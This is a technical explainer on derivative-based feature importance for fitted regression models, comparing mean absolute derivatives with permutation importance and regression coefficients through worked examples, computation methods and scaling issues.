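# Derivative-based feature importance for fitted regression models: what averaged absolute partial derivatives measure and where they mislead

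## Slopes, reliance and the questions an importance score can answer

Derivative-based feature importance ranks the inputs of a fitted regression model, a function estimated from data that predicts one number from several inputs. For each input, an analyst computes the slope of the prediction with respect to that input at every data point, then averages the absolute values. This score, the mean absolute derivative, is large when small changes in the input shift the prediction a lot, and zero when the function never uses the input.

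People want such rankings for different reasons. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, mention finding which inputs need precise measurement, making an opaque model easier to understand, and working out when a model may fail. Others hope to learn about the world that produced the data. No single number serves all of these purposes, and much of the trouble with importance scores comes from using a score suited to one purpose for another.

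### Fitted models, slopes and coefficients

Suppose that some quantity depends on several inputs through a function that nobody can write down. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe the usual way out: collect data points with known inputs and outcomes, choose a type of function, and tune its parameters until it does well by some criterion. The function that comes out is the fitted model. A made-up one for monthly rents might be

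rent = 100 + 12 × floor area + 80 × ceiling height,

with rent in euros, area in square metres and height in metres. For a flat of 50 square metres with 2.5-metre ceilings it gives 100 + 600 + 200 = 900 euros.

A partial derivative is the slope of the prediction in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If the ceiling height stays at 2.5 metres and the floor area increases from 50 to 51 square metres, the prediction rises from 900 to 912 euros, so the slope in floor area is 12 euros per square metre. Strictly, the derivative is the limit of this ratio as the step shrinks to zero, but in a linear model the ratio is the same for any step size and starting point. The slope is therefore 12 for every flat, and it is the number that multiplies floor area in the formula, which statisticians call the regression coefficient.

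According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), coefficients can be read directly as importances only if the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Ceiling height in metres and floor area in square metres are not on the same scale, so their coefficients of 80 and 12 don't yet show which input is more important.

Many fitted models also curve. If the term for floor area is instead 120 times the square root of floor area, the slope is 60 divided by that square root, which is 10 euros per square metre for a flat of 36 square metres and 6 for a flat of 100. No single coefficient gives the slope for every flat, so the derivative score averages over the data.

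A fitted model is an estimate, whatever its shape. Palar and colleagues warn that trends read off an inaccurate model misstate the relationship behind the data, and that equally accurate models of the same data can differ in substance. Fisher and colleagues likewise point out that an input that matters a great deal to one good model may hardly matter to another.

### Permutation importance

The main rival to the derivative score needs no slopes at all. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone has scrambled one of its inputs. Take three flats, all with 2.5-metre ceilings, and move their floor areas around:

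| Flat | Floor area | Actual rent | Prediction | Shuffled area | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 800 | 780 | 60 | 1,020 |
| B | 60 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 80 | 1,260 |
| C | 80 | 1,270 | 1,260 | 40 | 780 |

Before the shuffle, the predictions differ from the actual rents by 20, 20 and 10 euros, about 17 on average. After the shuffle, they differ by 220, 260 and 490 euros, about 323 on average. The increase of roughly 307 euros is the permutation importance of floor area. The same fitted model makes both sets of predictions.

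With real data, the score from a single shuffle depends on chance, so analysts repeat the shuffle and average the results. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, uses the example of a linear model fitted to data on diabetes patients. On patients held out from the fitting, the model has an R² of 0.356, meaning that its predictions account for 35.6% of the variance in the outcome. Over 30 shuffles, shuffling a blood measurement labelled s5 lowers R² by an average of 0.204, compared with 0.176 for body mass index and 0.088 for blood pressure. The page warns that the score reflects how much an input matters to this particular model, and that an input that looks unimportant in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

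### Four questions with one name

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach the word "importance" from the other end and ask what it would take for an input to be irrelevant. A zero slope is one condition. Statistical independence from the outcome is another, and so is the absence of any loss in accuracy when the input goes. These conditions do not coincide in general, and neither do the scores built on them. For someone ranking the inputs of a model that is already in hand, four questions need separate names:

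- Sensitivity: how fast does the prediction change when the input moves by a very small amount?
- Prediction reliance: how much do the predictions change when other values from the data replace the input's actual values?
- Accuracy reliance: how much accuracy does the model lose under the same replacement?
- Information: how much does the input tell about the outcome, whatever the model does with it?

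The mean absolute derivative measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a feature, whereas permutation importance measures how much its accuracy relies on that feature. In the three-flat example, the predictions moved by 240, 240 and 480 euros, so prediction reliance, measured as the average change, is 320 euros. That is close to the 307-euro loss of accuracy, but it measures the change in the predictions rather than in their error.

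Sensitivity and prediction reliance differ when inputs vary by different amounts. Suppose that ceilings in the rental data range only from 2.4 to 2.6 metres, while floor areas range from 30 to 120 square metres. The slope is steeper for ceiling height, at 80 euros per metre against 12 euros per square metre for floor area. But replacing a flat's ceiling height with another flat's can change its predicted rent by at most 16 euros, while replacing its floor area can change it by as much as 1,080. Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, a study of neural networks trained on mathematical data. Gradient-based scores identify the input with the "steepest immediate change in the output", permutation scores identify the inputs the model's accuracy depends on, and the inputs that rank high on one often differ from those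 that rank high on the other.

A model's predictions can depend on an input even when its accuracy does not. Suppose the outcome and the input x1 are unrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts that the outcome equals x1. Its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. Shuffling x1 changes the predictions by 2 in mean square, but the error stays at 2 because the shuffled values are also unrelated to the outcome. The model therefore has total prediction reliance on x1 but no accuracy reliance. Fisher and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason. Their measure, model reliance, divides the error after scrambling the input by the error before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. They contrast it with earlier work by Datta and colleagues, who measured how much predictions change, whether or not the error does.

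Deleting an input and fitting the model again measures neither kind of reliance. That comparison involves two models, as Fisher and colleagues point out, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the input.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the information an input gives about the outcome on its own from the information it adds once the other inputs are known. If the outcome is whether two tossed coins differ, neither coin gives any information on its own, but the two together determine the outcome. A slightly noisy copy of a useful input gives a lot of information on its own but adds none once the original is known. From here on, "information" means what an input gives on its own.

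### Two duplicate inputs, one of them ignored

Prediction reliance and information can lead to opposite conclusions about a feature's importance when another feature is a copy of it. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x1 varies from case to case, x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the outcome equals x2. The fitted model returns x2 and makes no mistakes. Its predictions don't rely on x1 at all, even though x1 contains all the information needed to determine the outcome.

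The model's slope with respect to x1 is zero everywhere, and shuffling x1 changes no prediction and adds no error. The input x1 therefore scores zero on sensitivity, prediction reliance and accuracy reliance. Yet it carries all the information about the outcome, because knowing x1 alone is enough to predict the outcome exactly. The zero scores reflect only which input this model uses. A different model that returned x1 would predict just as well on these data and would swap the scores of the two inputs.

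The reverse is possible too. Ewald and colleagues again take two identical inputs, but now the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts x1 − x2. As long as the inputs match, every prediction is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 breaks the match and raises the error to 3. So x1 has a permutation importance of 2 and a slope of 1, even though it carries no information about the outcome.

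Scores for x1 in these two cases and in the bad model described earlier, with reliance in squared units:

| Outcome and model | Sensitivity | Prediction reliance | Accuracy reliance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome equals x2, x1 is a copy, model returns x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complete |
| Outcome unrelated, x1 and x2 identical, model returns x1 − x2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Outcome unrelated, model returns x1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | none |

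The same thing happens in a milder form with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. They then divided the predictions among the inputs using two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory. One version depends only on the model's behaviour, and it gave body mass index nothing. The other follows correlations in the data and gave body mass index a share, because it is correlated with inputs the model uses.

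In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) modified a diabetes data set so that age was uncorrelated with the disease, then trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score inputs by altering them, still rated age as somewhat important. Rawal and colleagues count this against the two methods, which is fair if the aim is to learn about diabetes. But a nonzero score for age may be correct if the aim is to learn what the model responds to.

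Chen and colleagues tried both versions of their score on two practical problems. In the first, loan applicants wanted to lower the default risk a model assigned them, and changing the inputs ranked highest by the model-only version lowered it far more than changing those ranked highest by the other version. In the second, the goal was to find the 40 of 1,000 genes that determined a simulated drug response, and the version that spreads credit over correlated inputs recovered more of them. The mean absolute derivative suits problems like the first, because an applicant has to deal with the bank's particular model, while a biologist could fit a different one.

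### Causal effects are a separate matter

None of the four questions is about how the outcome would change if someone changed the input in the world. The rent model has no input for location, so if high ceilings are common in old buildings near the city centre, part of the coefficient of 80 on ceiling height may reflect location. In that case, a landlord who raised the ceilings by half a metre would add less than 40 euros to the monthly rent.

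Raskutti and colleagues simulate such a case, with hidden variables driving both the inputs and the outcome. The prediction function has a slope of 3 in each of six inputs, but changing any of those inputs directly would not change the outcome. They also describe the opposite error. If x determines an intermediate quantity m, and m determines the outcome, a model given both x and m can predict perfectly from m alone. Its slope in x is then zero, even though changing x would change the outcome.

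Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an experimenter assigns an input's values at random, and two further technical conditions hold, the input carries no information about the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on the outcome. This result concerns the outcome, not the model's predictions, so a poorly fitted model can still have a steep slope in an input that has no causal effect.

The derivative score is popular partly because it takes little compute. In a neural network or any other differentiable model, one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, gives the slopes for all inputs at a data point. The score is also familiar, since in a linear model it equals the absolute value of the ordinary regression coefficient.

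## Defining and computing the score

Every version of the derivative score starts from the same table, with one row per data point and one column per input. Each cell holds the partial derivative of the prediction with respect to that input at that data point. The versions differ in how they average each column.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Call the fitted model f, and write gᵢ for its partial derivative with respect to one input at data point i. Over n points, the averages for that input are:

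- mean signed derivative: (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n
- mean absolute derivative: (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) / n
- mean squared derivative: (g₁² + … + gₙ²) / n

In the linear rent model, the slope in floor area is 12 for every flat, so these come to 12, 12 and 144. Which one an analyst reports hardly matters here, but it does when the slope varies from point to point.

Suppose that f = x² and that x follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The slope is 2x, which is negative for half of the data and positive for the other half. The two halves cancel, so the mean signed derivative is 0, the same as for an input that the model never uses. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation. The average of |x| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the mean absolute derivative is about 1.60. The mean squared derivative is 4.

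In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) report an example of this cancellation in a trained network. They simulated an outcome equal to x1² − 0.5 × x2 plus a little noise, and gave the network a third input, x3, that was unrelated to the outcome. The mean signed derivative was near 0 for x1, near −0.5 for x2 and −0.003 for x3. These averages rank x2 first and make x1 look as irrelevant as x3. The mean absolute derivatives of the true function are 1.60, 0.50 and 0. Another of their data sets, daily electricity demand in Madrid, also has a U-shaped relationship with temperature. Demand rises with heating use in cold weather and with air conditioning use in hot weather, so a model's slope in temperature is negative in winter and positive in summer.

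The signed mean is also worth reporting, since it can be computed from the same table of derivatives. If its absolute value equals the mean absolute derivative, the prediction moves in the same direction at every data point where the slope is nonzero. If it is smaller, the slope is positive at some points and negative at others. The standard deviation of the slopes is useful too, but a large value can come from a curve or from an interaction with another input. Pizarroso and colleagues take it as a sign that the output depends on the input nonlinearly. But if f = x1 × x2, the slope in x1 is x2, which varies across the data even though f is linear in x1 when x2 is fixed.

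Squaring the derivatives also removes their signs, but it gives steep points more weight. Suppose we average over ten data points. The model's slope in input A is 1 at all of them, while its slope in input B is 5 at one point and 0 at the other nine. The mean absolute derivative is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks first. The mean squared derivative is 1 for A and 2.5 for B, so B ranks first.

The square of the mean absolute derivative never exceeds the mean squared derivative, because the difference between them is the variance of the absolute slopes, which can't be negative. For f = x², these two values are 2.55 and 4. The mean squared derivative is also at most the mean absolute derivative times the steepest slope. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, cite both bounds and call the two scores equivalent from a practical point of view. This is true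 of the computation, and both scores are zero for an input the model doesn't use, but they can rank inputs differently, as inputs A and B show.

Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, chose absolute values because a few extreme slopes affect them less. Kucherenko and Iooss favour squares, which have a provable connection to the variance of the predictions. When reading other people's results, it also helps to check whether a square root was taken. Pizarroso and colleagues use the name "mean squared sensitivity" for the root of the mean squared derivative. For f = x², this root is 2, whereas the mean squared derivative is 4.

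### The average gradient outer product

Averaging each column separately loses any pattern across columns, but the average gradient outer product keeps some of it. The gradient at a data point is the list of slopes in all d inputs, and its outer product is the d-by-d matrix of each slope multiplied by every slope, including itself. The average gradient outer product is the mean of these matrices over the data. Its diagonal contains the mean squared derivative with respect to each input.

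As an example, take f = (x1 − x2)² with two independent standard normal inputs. The slope in x1 is 2(x1 − x2), and the slope in x2 is the same with the opposite sign. In the matrix of averaged slope products, both diagonal entries are 8 and both off-diagonal entries are −8. The diagonal alone ranks the inputs equally. The off-diagonal entries are negative and as large as the diagonal ones, which shows that the two slopes always cancel. Raising both inputs by the same small amount therefore doesn't change the prediction, because the model uses only their difference.

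Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, build a prediction method around this matrix. They read the relevance of single inputs off its diagonal. They also compute its leading eigenvector, the direction along which the predictions vary most, then split the data in half along that direction and fit separate models to the parts. They split the data because any average of slopes can hide the fact that different inputs matter for different predictions. In one simulated example, the outcome depends on x1, x3 and x5 when x0 is positive, and on x9, x11 and x13 when it is not. An average over all the data marks all seven inputs as relevant but doesn't show that each prediction involves only some of them.

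### Where the score came from

Researchers arrived at averaged slopes in at least two ways. One group worked with slow computer simulations that had many inputs, and wanted to find the inputs they could safely ignore. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) describes a method for this. Each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and that range is divided into a few levels to form a grid. The analyst runs the simulation at a random grid point, then moves one input by a fixed step and runs it again. The change in the output divided by the step is the elementary effect of that input. The analyst then moves another input from the new position, continuing in random order until every input has moved once. With k inputs, this path takes k + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. Morris repeated it from r random starting points, for r(k + 1) runs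 in all, and summarised each input by the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects.

Morris averaged the effects with their signs, so effects in opposite directions could cancel and an influential input could have a mean near zero. To catch this, Morris also looked at the standard deviation, which Campolongo and colleagues found awkward for models with many inputs and outputs. They averaged the absolute values instead and called the result μ*, which is enough on its own to rank the inputs. They also changed how paths are chosen, generating 500 to 1,000 candidates and running the simulation only on a small set, for example ten, that are as far apart as possible.

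An elementary effect is a slope over a long step. With four levels, the usual step is two thirds of the input's range, so elementary effects can miss variation over shorter distances, as Kucherenko and Iooss point out. In the extreme case of sin(3πx), which repeats exactly every two thirds, all elementary effects are 0, although the mean absolute derivative between 0 and 1 is 6. As the step shrinks towards zero, μ* becomes the mean absolute derivative. Sobol' and Gershman proposed a measure based on averaged derivatives, and Kucherenko and colleagues later added others and named the family derivative-based global sensitivity measures (DGSM). In that literature, DGSM usually refers to the mean squared derivative.

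The other group wanted to know how neural networks used their inputs. Pizarroso and colleagues trace the "partial derivatives method" to papers by Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek in 1995 and by Muñoz and Czernichow in 1998, among others. The idea later reappeared in image recognition, where a map of the slopes in each pixel became known as a saliency map. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) credits the gradient method to Simonyan and colleagues in 2013, 18 years after the Dimopoulos paper. *Knowledge Discovery from Atomic Structures using Feature Importances* (Linja, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the saliency work as an independent rediscovery.

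The score has no settled name. Linja and colleagues call it mean absolute sensitivity and use it to rank between 1,100 and 5,400 descriptors of molecules and nanoparticles. *Deep Fundamental Factor Models* (Dixon and Polson, 2020) uses the term "model sensitivities" and presents the slopes to asset managers as the counterpart of linear regression coefficients. A search for evidence on the score has to cover all of these names.

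### Choosing the output and the data points

An analyst first has to choose which number to differentiate, normally the regression model's prediction in its original units. Many networks predict a standardised outcome, so their slopes need converting. *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025), for example, keeps the inputs normalised but converts the outputs back to their original units before differentiation. With a single output, this conversion multiplies every slope by the same constant, so it can't change the feature ranking.

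When a model has several outputs, averaging the score over them can make the ranking of inputs depend on the outputs' units. If a model predicts both a flat's rent in euros and the number of days it will stay on the market, the average will mostly reflect whichever output has the larger numbers. Signs can also cancel across outputs. Pizarroso and colleagues average the signed means of all outputs, so an input that raises one output by 2 and lowers another by 2 gets a score of 0. For a classifier whose outputs are probabilities that add up to 1, every input gets 0, because whatever one probability gains the others lose. Reporting a separate ranking for each output avoids both problems. If a single ranking is necessary, it is safer to put the outputs on a common scale and average their absolute or squared slopes, much as Beaglehole and colleagues average the gradient outer product over outputs.

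The definition of the score must also specify where to evaluate the slopes. The neural-network papers mostly use the training data, while the DGSM literature uses points simulated from a distribution chosen for the inputs. The same function can have different scores under different input distributions. For f = x², the mean absolute derivative is 1.60 if x is standard normal, 1 if x is uniform between 0 and 1, and 3 if x is uniform between −3 and 3.

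Computing the slopes doesn't require known outcomes, so the score can be averaged over any set of realistic inputs, preferably ones that resemble the cases the ranking is meant to describe. Training points are usually fine, but a flexible model can bend sharply to pass through them. An easy way to check for this is to compare the scores with those computed on held-out points. Simulating points by drawing each input separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 30-square-metre flat with six bedrooms, and nothing in the data controls the model's slope there.

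### Computing the slopes

A small network shows how backpropagation produces the slopes. It has two inputs and two hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

h1 = max(0, 2 × x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

f = 3 × h1 − 2 × h2

At the point x1 = 2, x2 = 1, the weighted sums are 3 and 2, and the prediction is 9 − 4 = 5. Backpropagation starts from the prediction and works towards the inputs. The prediction changes by 3 per unit of h1 and by −2 per unit of h2. Both weighted sums are positive, so each hidden unit changes one for one with its sum. A unit with a negative sum would stay at zero and contribute nothing. The sums change by 2 and 1 per unit of x1. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives a slope in x1 of 3 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 4. The sums change by −1 and 1 per unit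 of x2, so the slope in x2 is 3 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 = −5. For larger networks, standard software automatically does the same multiplications in matrix form.

Repeating this at three more points gives the full table:

| x1 | x2 | Units above zero | Prediction | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | both | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | h1 only | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| 0 | 3 | h2 only | −4 | −2 | −2 |
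| −1 | 0 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Finite differences give the same slopes without access to the inside of the model. Moving x1 from 2 to 2.01 in the first row raises the prediction from 5 to 5.04, and 0.04 / 0.01 is 4. A step that is too large can give the wrong slope. In the second row, a step of 2 in x1 raises the prediction from 9 to 19, which gives a slope of 5 when the slope at the point is 6, because h2 switches on halfway. If the step is too small, rounding can erase it. In single-precision arithmetic, 2 + 0.0000001 rounds back to 2, so the prediction doesn't change and the slope comes out as 0. Comparing the slopes from two step sizes that differ by a factor of ten usually reveals either error.

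The two methods differ in how much computation they need. Finite differences need d + 1 predictions per data point, one at the point itself and one for each moved input. Backpropagation, also called reverse-mode differentiation, gets all d slopes with at most four to six times the computation of one prediction, according to Kucherenko and Iooss. With 50 inputs and 1,000 points, finite differences need 51,000 predictions, while backpropagation needs the equivalent of 6,000 at most. With three inputs, finite differences need only four predictions per point and are no worse. If the model has several outputs, backpropagation needs a separate backward pass for each output.

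ReLU networks have kinks, where a unit's weighted sum is exactly zero and the slope differs on each side. In the example network, one lies at x1 = 1, x2 = 2, where the slope in x1 is −2 just to the left and 4 just to the right. Software has to use a single value there, and Pizarroso and colleagues treat a unit with a sum of exactly zero as switched off, which gives −2. The choice barely affects an average when the inputs are continuous measurements, because hardly any data points fall exactly on a kink. Inputs that take only a few whole-number values can land on one more often.

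Dixon and Polson go further and rule out ReLU networks for this purpose because their slopes jump. In their stock-return data, a ReLU network with 100 units per layer performed best in cross-validation, but for the interpretable version they switched to a smooth activation function, tanh, with 50 units per layer. That seems too large a change to make for the sake of an average, because the scores then rank the inputs of a different model. They also derive the slopes of ReLU networks as step functions and prove that the variance of those slopes is bounded, so the average is well defined. The jumps are a better reason to distrust the slope at a single point than to distrust the average.

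Kinks are not always rare, though. The models that Linja and colleagues use predict from the distances between a new case and a set of reference cases taken from the training data. Each distance has a kink at its reference case, where it reaches zero. Averaging over the training data therefore includes a kink at every reference case, and their formula sets the contribution of that one distance to zero. A similar fix would not work for decision trees, because their predictions change only in jumps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

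### Averages, standard errors and percentages

The columns of the network's table average out as follows:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed derivative | 2 | −2.5 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mean squared derivative | 14 | 9.5 |

Ranking by the size of the signed mean puts x2 first. The other two averages put x1 first, because its slope of −2 in the third row no longer cancels out positive slopes.

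The data points are a sample, so each average needs a standard error. For the mean absolute derivative, this is the standard deviation of the absolute slopes divided by the square root of the number of points. The absolute slopes in x1 are 4, 6, 2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2.58, so the standard error is 1.29. To compare two inputs, it is better to average the differences between their absolute slopes at each point, since both slopes come from the same rows. Here the differences are −1, 3, 0 and 0, which average 0.5 with a standard error of 0.87, so four points are too few to rank the two inputs. The standard error shrinks with more data. For f = x² and 400 standard normal points, it is 0.06 on a score of 1.60.

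This standard error treats the fitted model as fixed, so it doesn't include how much the slopes would change if the analyst retrained the network from different starting weights. Pizarroso and colleagues expect little change, arguing that networks that predict precisely enough will have the same derivatives however they were trained. They checked this by training 50 networks at each of three sizes. But Zou and Tian (2026) warn in *GRIP2* that when data are noisy and inputs are strongly correlated, scores computed from an already trained model, including gradient-based scores, can differ a lot between equally accurate models.

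One response is to average over an ensemble of trained models, which can be done in two ways. Suppose two models have slopes of 2 and −2 at some point. Averaging their absolute slopes gives 2. Averaging their predictions and then taking the absolute slope gives 0, because the slopes cancel. The second method never gives a larger value than the first. If people will use the averaged prediction, that is the function to differentiate. The average of the separate scores instead describes a typical member of the ensemble.

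As a last step, many authors divide each score by the total so that the scores add up to 100%. In the example, x1 gets 3 / 5.5, or 55%, and x2 gets 45%. With the mean squared derivative, the split is 60% to 40%. These are shares of a sum of slopes, and they don't mean that x1 accounts for 55% of the predictions or of their variance. They also depend on which inputs are in the list: a third input with a score of 5.5 would halve both percentages even if the other two slopes stayed the same. It therefore helps to report the raw scores next to the percentages. Dividing by the total also doesn't correct for inputs measured in different units. That requires multiplying each score by the input's spread.

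### Gradients of the prediction and gradients of the loss

Some authors differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, instead of the prediction. If the loss at a data point is half the squared error, with error defined as prediction minus outcome, then by the chain rule its slope is the prediction's slope multiplied by the error. A loss-based score therefore averages the prediction's slopes, weighting each by the size of the error at that point.

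In a linear regression, the weighting does not change the ranking. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (Song and Li, 2019) shows that the mean absolute gradient of the loss in this case is the absolute coefficient times the mean absolute error. For the three flats in the shuffling example, the errors averaged about 17 euros, so floor area would score 200 and ceiling height 1,333, in the same proportion as their coefficients of 12 and 80.

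In a curved model the ranking can change. Suppose the outcomes at the four points of the example network are 8, 9, −3 and 1, so that the errors are 3, 0, 1 and 1. The loss-based score is then (12 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 3.5 for x1 and (15 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 4.25 for x2, so x2 now ranks first. The second data point, where the prediction is steepest in x1, contributes nothing to either score because the model's error there is zero. A model that reproduced all of its training outcomes exactly would give every input a loss-based score of zero on those data, however steep its predictions were.

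Song and Li used the gradient of the loss partly because the loss is a single number, so they didn't need a rule for combining the outputs of a network that has several. They also had a different aim, which was to discard irrelevant inputs step by step while retraining the network. In a simulated regression with 784 inputs, of which 64 mattered, their procedure kept on average 63.96 of the 64 and about 7 of the others. They averaged squared gradients and report that absolute values gave similar results. Loss gradients can therefore work well for selecting inputs during training. For describing what a finished regression model responds to, the gradient of the prediction is the direct measure, and the loss is no more convenient when the model has one output, because the prediction is then also a single number.

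Published work doesn't always distinguish the gradient of the prediction from the gradient of the error. *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision* (Wang, Foti and colleagues, 2026) ranks the inputs of a model that maps fine-particle pollution across Europe. Its formula averages the absolute gradient of the squared error and converts the result to percentages, but the paper describes this as a measure of how sensitive the model's output is. An input can get a high percentage under that formula because the predictions change steeply with it everywhere, or because they change moderately with it in places where the model makes large errors, and only the gradient of the prediction can distinguish these cases.

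## Input scaling and the comparison with regression coefficients

The mean absolute derivative is measured in units of the prediction per unit of the input. In the rent model, floor area scores 12 euros per square metre and ceiling height scores 80 euros per metre. If the data file gave ceiling heights in centimetres, ceiling height would score 0.80 euros per centimetre and drop from first place to second, although the model would predict the same rent for every flat.

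### How a change of units changes the slope

Suppose an analyst replaces an input x with z = c × x, where c is a nonzero constant, and rewrites the fitted model f to take z. For example, converting ceiling height from metres to centimetres makes c = 100. The rewritten model predicts f(z / c), so by the chain rule its slope in z is the old slope in x divided by c. The change therefore divides the mean signed derivative by c, the mean absolute derivative by |c| and the mean squared derivative by c². The predictions stay the same, and so does permutation importance, because a shuffle gives each flat another flat's ceiling height in either unit.

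Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, reports a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height, using national survey data. The slope is 0.024 per inch, 0.00096 per millimetre or 1,549 per mile, so height could rank almost anywhere among a model's inputs by raw slope, depending on the unit.

Adding a constant to an input does not change its slope. Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin therefore leaves the score unchanged, while converting it to Fahrenheit divides the score by 1.8. Scores that depend on the input's value as well as its slope can change when a constant is added. Bardos, Guillera-Arroita and Wintle (2015), in *Covariate influence in spatially autocorrelated occupancy and abundance data*, define the "impact" of an input as the average change in the predictions when its coefficient is set to zero. In a linear model,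 this equals the absolute coefficient times the average absolute value of the input. They point out that adding a large enough constant to the input can make its impact arbitrarily large.

The rule covers only rescaling by a fixed factor. A logarithmic or rank transform stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so no single c converts the old scores to the new ones.

### Multiplying by the spread

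The usual way to remove the input's unit is to multiply the mean absolute derivative by the input's standard deviation, which gives the spread-scaled score. Multiplying the input by a constant c to change its unit divides the mean absolute derivative by |c| and multiplies the standard deviation by |c|, so the score stays the same. The score is in the units of the prediction, so scores for different inputs are comparable at least in that sense.

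Take f = 3 × x1 + 0.1 × x2, where x1 has a standard deviation of 1 and x2 has a standard deviation of 100:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute derivative | 3 | 0.1 |
| Share of the total | 97% | 3% |
| Spread-scaled score | 3 | 10 |
| Share of the total | 23% | 77% |

The ranking reverses because the slope in x2 is 30 times smaller but x2 varies 100 times as much.

Akazan and Mbingui (2025), in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use this score for a type of neural network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They multiply the mean absolute derivative by either the standard deviation or the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). They compute both factors on held-out data.

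In a linear model, the spread-scaled score is the absolute value of the standardised coefficient, converted to the outcome's units. An input's standardised coefficient is its ordinary coefficient times the input's standard deviation, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. It gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a change of one standard deviation in the input. If the outcome in the example has a standard deviation of 12, the spread-scaled scores of 3 and 10 correspond to standardised coefficients of 3 / 12 = 0.25 and 10 / 12 = 0.83. Every score is divided by the same number, so the ranking of the inputs does not change.

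### Interactions

Mean absolute derivatives need not match the sizes of regression coefficients when the effect of one input depends on another. Let f = x1 × x2, with two independent standard normal inputs. A linear regression of f on x1 and x2 gives both a coefficient of 0, because x1 raises the prediction when x2 is positive and lowers it just as much when x2 is negative. Adding the product as a third term gives the product a coefficient of 1 and leaves the other two at 0. But the slope in x1 is x2 and the slope in x2 is x1, so each input has a mean absolute derivative of 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. Both standard deviations are 1, so the spread-scaled scores are also 0.80.

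When a model contains the product of two inputs, the coefficient on each input alone also depends on where the other input's zero lies. Gelman fitted a regression of Americans' party identification, on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), using data on 989 people from 1992. The model includes income, political ideology and their product. With the inputs as originally coded, the coefficient on income is −0.43. After Gelman subtracted each numeric input's mean and divided by two standard deviations, it was +0.41. Both versions make the same predictions, with an R² of 0.49.

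The sign flips because the two coefficients are slopes at different values of ideology. The product term has a coefficient of 0.15 in the original units, so the slope in income is −0.43 + 0.15 × ideology. The coefficient of −0.43 is the slope at an ideology of 0, which is outside the scale of 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), while 0.41 is the slope at average ideology, in the new units. Across the real scale, the slope runs from −0.28 to +0.62. The mean absolute derivative averages the size of this slope over the respondents, and it is the same for both versions of the model once the analyst converts the units. Gelman warns that in models like this one, rescaling the coefficients after fitting is not enough and the regression has to be run again on the rescaled inputs, which the derivative score doesn't require.

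Coefficients can also mislead when compared across different types of model. Ecologists sometimes predict whether a species occurs at a site from the climate there and its presence at neighbouring sites. Several studies found that the climate coefficients in such models were far smaller than in ordinary regressions, and concluded that the models were biased. Bardos and colleagues compared simulated predictions and found that climate had a similar influence in both types of model, because its effects also pass from site to site. The derivative score has the same problem if the neighbours' values count as inputs and stay fixed, because the slope in climate is then just as small as the coefficient suggests.

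### Average derivatives in econometrics

In the 1980s, econometricians averaged slopes for another purpose, to estimate the coefficients of single-index models without knowing the shape of the curve F. In these models, the expected outcome is F(a + b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + …), where the weighted sum in brackets is the index and F can be any smooth function. The slope in each input is the slope of F times that input's coefficient.

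For example, let F be the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability, and let the index be 2 × x1 − x2. Where the index is 0, the slope of F is 0.25, so the slopes in x1 and x2 are 0.50 and −0.25. Where the index is 2, the slope of F is about 0.105, so the slopes in x1 and x2 are about 0.21 and −0.105. Their ratio is −2 at both points, the same as the ratio of the coefficients. Any average of the slopes across points has this ratio too.

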